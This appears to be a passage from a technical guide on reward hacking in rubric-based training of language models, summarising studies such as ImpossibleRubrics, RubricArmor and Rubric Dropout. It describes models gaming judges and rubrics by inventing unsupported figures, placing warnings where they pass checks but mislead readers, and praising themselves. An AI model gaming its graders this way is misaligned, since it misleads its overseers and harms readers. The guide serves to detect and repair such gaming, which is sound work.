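A held-out check becomes less reliable each time somebody acts on its result, even if the author never sees it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this by simulating an analyst trying to predict random labels. Each label was a coin flip, so no method's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes.

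The analyst kept only attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a predictor. It was right more than 63% of the time on the held-out examples but only about 50% of the time on fresh ones. The analyst had used the held-out examples only to choose attributes, but that was enough to make the accuracy measured on them misleading.

The backup company does something similar if it tries many prompts and keeps those with the best reference scores. Dwork and colleagues also list deciding when to stop among the uses that can make a held-out set less reliable.

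Their remedy is to reveal less about the held-out set. In one of their methods, the team gets only yes-or-no answers from it and limits the number of questions and alarms. The chance of a misleading result is then at most the chance on fresh data multiplied by the number of possible sequences of earlier answers.

For example, with 600 held-out pages, the chance that the measured pass rate is off by at least 10 points is at most about 1 in 80,000. After 30 answers with at most one alarm, there are 31 possible sequences, so the chance is still below 0.04%. If the team allows three alarms, there are 4,526 possible sequences, and the upper limit on the chance rises to 5.6%. If the team sees the exact score every time, there are too many possible sequences for the formula to give a useful limit.

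One person at the company could keep the held-out results and tell the people who tune the author only "continue" or "stop". After a "stop", they will need the full figures to find out what went wrong. The pages they study then become ordinary test cases, and the company adds new pages to the held-out set to replace them. The company should log who saw which results and what they changed afterwards. It should also keep one set of notes that nobody uses until the final test before release.

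### Secrecy and auditing

Lint rules are easy to audit because anyone can read them, but a held-out rule stops working if the people tuning the author can read it, because they may unintentionally write a prompt that helps the author avoid triggering it. If the check is secret, though, outsiders can't tell whether it is fair or whether the company changed it after seeing a bad result.

The company can keep most of its standards public and hide only the test material. For example, Requirement 9 stays in the style sheet, while the notes about the Outbox folder are secret. An auditor with no role in tuning the author can inspect the hidden files at any time. The company can also publish a hash of those files before optimisation starts, then release the files when it retires them. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to confirm that the company hasn't changed the tests.

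Held-out checks shouldn't decide whether individual pages pass. An author whose page failed couldn't find out why, and repeated failures would gradually reveal the rule. If a held-out check exposes a dangerous instruction on a live page, an editor should correct the instruction immediately, and the company should treat that check as visible to authors from then on.

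## Repairing the checks and changing them during use

A held-out check can reveal gaming but can't stop it. To stop gaming, a team has to change the checks, change how it rewards passing them, or optimise less. The team can start before the author has trained on anything, by attacking its own checks.

### Attacking a rubric before use

Many teams have a language model write their rubrics because experts are expensive. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such rubrics reward dishonest answers, using 169 tasks that call for a conclusion the supplied documents can't support. One task calls for a single percentage for the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the documents report no prevention trials. An honest answer has to explain that the documents give no such figure.

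The test has four stages:

1. A model reads the question and the documents and writes a rubric.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes the answer it expects to score highest, whether or not it is honest.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores that answer and a prepared honest answer against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 compares the attacking answer with a certificate, which lists what an honest answer must do and which claims it can't make.

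A rubric fails if the attacking answer violates the certificate but scores at least as high as the honest one. On the ivermectin task, a rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant the drug never works. The attacking answer scored 100 out of 100 and the honest one scored 36.

Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks. The failure rate ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 hard tasks, which the researchers chose because earlier rubrics had failed on them, it ranged from 36% to 98%. A generic rubric that required decisive, well-cited answers failed on 64% of the hard tasks, and rubrics from seven of the eleven models failed at least as often. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can guide an attacker. For example, if a criterion requires a threshold, the attacker knows which number to invent.

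Rubrics based on the certificates never failed on the hard tasks. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same certificates determined which answers counted as dishonest.

The failure rates also depend heavily on the model that applies the certificate. The researchers changed only that model and kept the 45 rubrics, the attacking answers and the scores fixed. The failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is therefore better for finding bad criteria than for estimating how common they are.

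When the rubric writer was told to reward faithful use of the evidence, failures on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only Claude Sonnet 5's drop was clearly larger than chance would explain, and it no longer was after correcting for the three comparisons.

The backup company can run a similar test by giving the author notes that don't mention how long the program keeps deleted files and asking for a page that states the period. If a page that invents "30 days" scores higher than one that leaves the period for the engineer to fill in, the style sheet rewards made-up facts.

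### Repairing what the attack finds

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of attack into a repair loop called RubricArmor. One model writes a rubric for a task, and an attacker then tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. For example, if the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the rubric checks only for "Paris", an answer that names Paris but says it is in Asia gets full marks.

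An attack counts only if one judge passes the answer on every criterion in the rubric and a second judge, which never sees the rubric, confirms that the defect is real and serious. A repair model then makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the defect. The revised rubric has to fail the bad answer, and a reviewer has to agree that the change is justified and wouldn't exclude valid answers. The loop runs for up to seven rounds but stops early after three in a row without an accepted repair.

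The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The original rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, counting ties as half. After the repairs, that figure rose to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method.

Most of the gain depended on the attacker writing actual bad answers. Accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect. A team that asks a model to criticise its style sheet should therefore also ask it to write a bad page that passes the style sheet.

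The repaired rubrics also worked better as training rewards. Across three small models and five measures, they gave the best result in 13 of 15 cases. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training on the original rubrics and 33.6% after training on the repaired ones. None of these experiments measured gaming directly, and the researchers describe their evidence that RubricArmor reduces it as indirect.

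The loop regrades the bad answer after each repair, but it relies on the reviewer to notice whether the repaired check would wrongly fail good answers. An easy fix is for the backup company to also run each new version of the check on pages that its editors have approved.

### Rewarding a different part of the rubric each time

Repairs before training can't anticipate everything the author will find. Rubric Dropout makes shortcuts less reliable by changing which criteria count. Yang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind RubricArmor, tested it in the experiments where they compared a training judge with a reference judge. It works as follows:

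1. For each prompt, the system picks a random share of the criteria to ignore, such as half, but always keeps at least three.
2. The author writes 16 answers, and the judge grades each one on the whole rubric in a single call.
3. The reward for each answer is the weight of the kept criteria that it meets, divided by the total weight of the kept criteria. All 16 answers to a prompt use the same subset.
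4. At the next training step, the system draws new subsets.
5. Every evaluation uses the full rubric.

The answers have to be scored on the same subset of criteria because RL uses the differences between their scores. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria, and each answer is scored on three chosen separately. An answer that meets three of the six could get full marks, while one that meets four could get only a third.

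The table shows the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late score | Science, best score | Science, late score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

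Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak when no criteria were dropped and 16.4 points when half were. The share of criteria that the training judge credited and the reference judge rejected also fell, from 37.3% to 29.5% in science and from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine. Rewards on the training questions hardly changed, so dropout hadn't simply slowed learning. Dropping 60% of the criteria was too much in medicine, where the late score fell to 27.7%.

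The gain of about two points in medicine comes from single runs and could be partly luck. Yang and colleagues offer the intuition that the method works because the author can't rely on any one criterion. Each question came up only once or twice in 600 steps, so the effect probably comes mostly from generic criteria such as "well-organized", which appear in many rubrics. A style sheet applies the same criteria to every page, so the method may work well there, but nobody has tested that.

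Ignoring criteria at random has less effect when some are near-duplicates. Suppose the style sheet has three criteria against padding, and each has a 50% chance of being ignored. All three are ignored together only 12.5% of the time, so cutting padding is still rewarded 87.5% of the time, and so is any trick that makes padding harder to notice. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so all three would be ignored half the time. This raised the late score by another 1.5 points in science and 0.8 in medicine.

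Dropout can't help with a fault that no criterion covers, or with a trick that sways the judge on every criterion at once, such as self-praise. The company would also want to keep criterion 7b, on claims about the reader's files, in every subset. The researchers suggest protecting essential criteria this way but didn't try it.

### Rewriting the rubric as the author changes

Dropout only uses criteria that somebody has already written. Other methods write new ones during training, based on what the author is producing.

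*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) started with rubrics written by people. For each prompt, a model compared eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current author and one from an earlier version. The model turned differences that the rubric didn't cover into new criteria, and about eight remained after duplicates were removed.

The researchers tested every version on the same human-written criteria, so the scores are comparable. Adding criteria to the original rubrics raised the score from 61.0 to 63.2 on general requests and from 39.2 to 41.5 on expert science and mathematics questions. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose much more, from 46.4% to 55.0%. After adjusting for length, it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so much of that gain may reflect longer answers.

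In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to research questions on the web and write long answers with citations. Each question has some permanent criteria, which another model writes from search results before training. During training, that model adds criteria for new strengths and penalties for new bad habits. For example, it can add a penalty for copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate.

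To keep the list short, the system removes any added criterion that gives every answer the same score, then keeps those that separate the answers most. But this also removes a penalty that has worked, because once no answer shows the bad habit, the penalty scores every answer the same. The habit could then return and persist until the model writes a new penalty.

Favouring the criteria that separate answers most may also be risky. Yang and colleagues tried a related method that gave such criteria more weight. Its late score in medicine was 27.0%, below the 28.2% with no remedy. They suggest that the author may be learning to game the very criteria on which answers differ. DR Tulu's average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6 during RL, but this before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much the changing criteria contributed.

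*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) goes furthest, with a new rubric for every set of eight answers. It trains the model that writes the rubrics with two rewards. The first is for criteria that some answers meet and others don't. Alone, this could favour irrelevant differences, or even criteria that score the worse answer higher, so the second is for rubrics that correctly rank a separate set of answers whose order is already known.

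An author trained this way won 67.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 58.5% for one trained with fixed rubrics written by a much larger model. Training took 3.0 times as many processor hours as with a simple rule-based reward. Training with the fixed rubrics took 2.5 times as many, not counting the work of writing them. WeChat now uses a model trained with DynamicRubric to answer all queries in its AI search. In a live test against the previous model, people searched more, stayed longer and gave more positive signals. These results support the new model as a whole, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from changing the rubrics.

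All of these methods make the training score harder to interpret. Suppose a page meets eight of ten criteria and scores 0.80. If the team then adds two criteria that the page fails, the score drops to 0.67 even though the page hasn't changed.

| Method | What changes | What a team can still compare over time |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | Which criteria count | Scores on the full rubric |
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | The added criteria | Scores on the human-written criteria |
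| DR Tulu | The added criteria | Scores on the permanent criteria |
| DynamicRubric | The whole rubric | Only results on separate tests |

A team that changes its rubric should therefore keep a fixed set of criteria for measurement. It should also save old drafts so it can regrade them when it needs to compare two versions.

### Turning a shortcut into a repair

A team that edits its style sheet by hand can repair it with a method similar to RubricArmor's. Suppose the hidden test for requirement 9 (each warning comes before the step it concerns) finds 14 pages with a shortcut. Nine put all the warnings at the top, and five leave out the warning.

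First, an editor who hasn't seen the verdicts reads the pages and confirms that they could harm a reader. Then the company works out why the pages passed. In this case the judge applied requirement 9 correctly. Both shortcuts meet the requirement as written, so a stronger judge would pass the same pages.

| Possible repair | Wording | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten requirement | "Each warning comes directly before the step it concerns." | The nine pages with warnings at the top |
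| New criterion | "If the notes say that a step deletes or overwrites files, the page warns the reader about it." | The five pages with no warning |
| New lint rule | Flag a page with two or more warning boxes before step 1. | Some of the nine, but not warnings in ordinary sentences |

The company needs the first two repairs. The lint rule adds little here because the judge already checks every page against requirement 9. A lint rule is a better repair when the shortcut produces a pattern that the author can't easily disguise, such as a comment that switches off a Vale rule.

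Next, the company tests the repairs on the 14 bad pages and on 100 approved ones. Suppose the new requirement 9 rejects eight approved pages that begin with "Don't turn off the computer until the restore has finished." That warning applies to every step, so it belongs at the top. The company adds "A warning about the whole task may come before step 1" to the requirement and tests both sets again. It also retests pages that exposed earlier shortcuts, in case the new wording allows one of those shortcuts again.

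Qin and colleagues had to make a similar repair to one of their own certificates. The evidence was too weak to show whether vitamin D reduces deaths, but the certificate rejected only an overconfident "yes" and accepted an equally unsupported "no". They changed it to reject unsupported claims in both directions, confirmed that it now caught the answer it had missed, and had the new version checked in a separate audit.

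After the repair, the hidden test needs new notes.

### When the patches never end

The new exception gives the author another way to get around the check. The author could present every warning as a warning about the whole task, or write "Be careful" before every step. Patching each of these would likely lead to further variations.

A long list of patches also makes the checks worse, because each patch adds false alarms if a page must pass every check, or reduces the weight of the other checks if the score is an average.

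RubricArmor shows that a rubric can improve without growing much. On one set of tasks, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, because many repairs reworded a criterion instead of adding one. When the company has to patch the same fault twice, it should look for a more general requirement. For the warnings, this could be "A reader who follows the steps one at a time sees each warning just before it matters." Similarly, He and colleagues added two general criteria to every rubric instead of banning each phrase of self-praise. CALIF avoids lists altogether by rewarding answers that would be natural without the constraint.

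The company should also try to remove old lint rules. A rule that never fires may be useless, or it may be the reason the author avoids the fault. To find out, the company can stop showing the rule to the author and run it as a held-out check. If the fault doesn't return after further optimisation, the company can delete the rule.

### A stronger judge, more rules or less optimisation

The held-out measurements help a team decide what to change.

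| Remedy | When it fits | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | The training judge's score rises while the reference judge's falls. | Faults that the criteria don't cover |
| More or better rules | Both judges' scores rise, but editors like the pages less. | A judge that misapplies clear criteria |
| Less optimisation | Any trusted measurement starts to fall. | Checks that were wrong from the start |

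A stronger judge model can reduce many kinds of mistakes at once without anyone having to identify them first, but the team pays more to check every draft.

Of the three remedies, better rules are the cheapest to run and the only one that can make the author aware of a requirement nobody had written down. But they take time to write and test, and they mostly cover shortcuts somebody has already thought of.

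Stopping training early saves money and works even if nobody understands the problem yet. In the dropout experiments, the best science score without dropout was 67.5%, about ten points higher than the late score with dropout. Even allowing for some luck in the best score, a gap that large suggests stopping at the right time would have helped more than changing the reward and continuing to train. But a team that stops gives up whatever the author could have learned from better checks.

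A flawed rubric can also be usable if the optimisation against it is light. Qin and colleagues took 18 of their hard tasks and had Claude Sonnet write five answers to each without seeing the rubric. The answer with the highest rubric score was dishonest 28% of the time, compared with 44% for an answer chosen at random. All of those dishonest top-scoring answers came from five tasks where Sonnet had written no honest answer. On the other 13, the top-scoring answer was always honest. The sample is small, and a training run produces far more than five answers.

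When the backup company finds a shortcut, it should therefore return to the last version of the author that its editors preferred. It can then read the failed pages to see whether the judge or the style sheet was at fault. Training can resume once the repaired checks reject those pages and still accept the approved ones.
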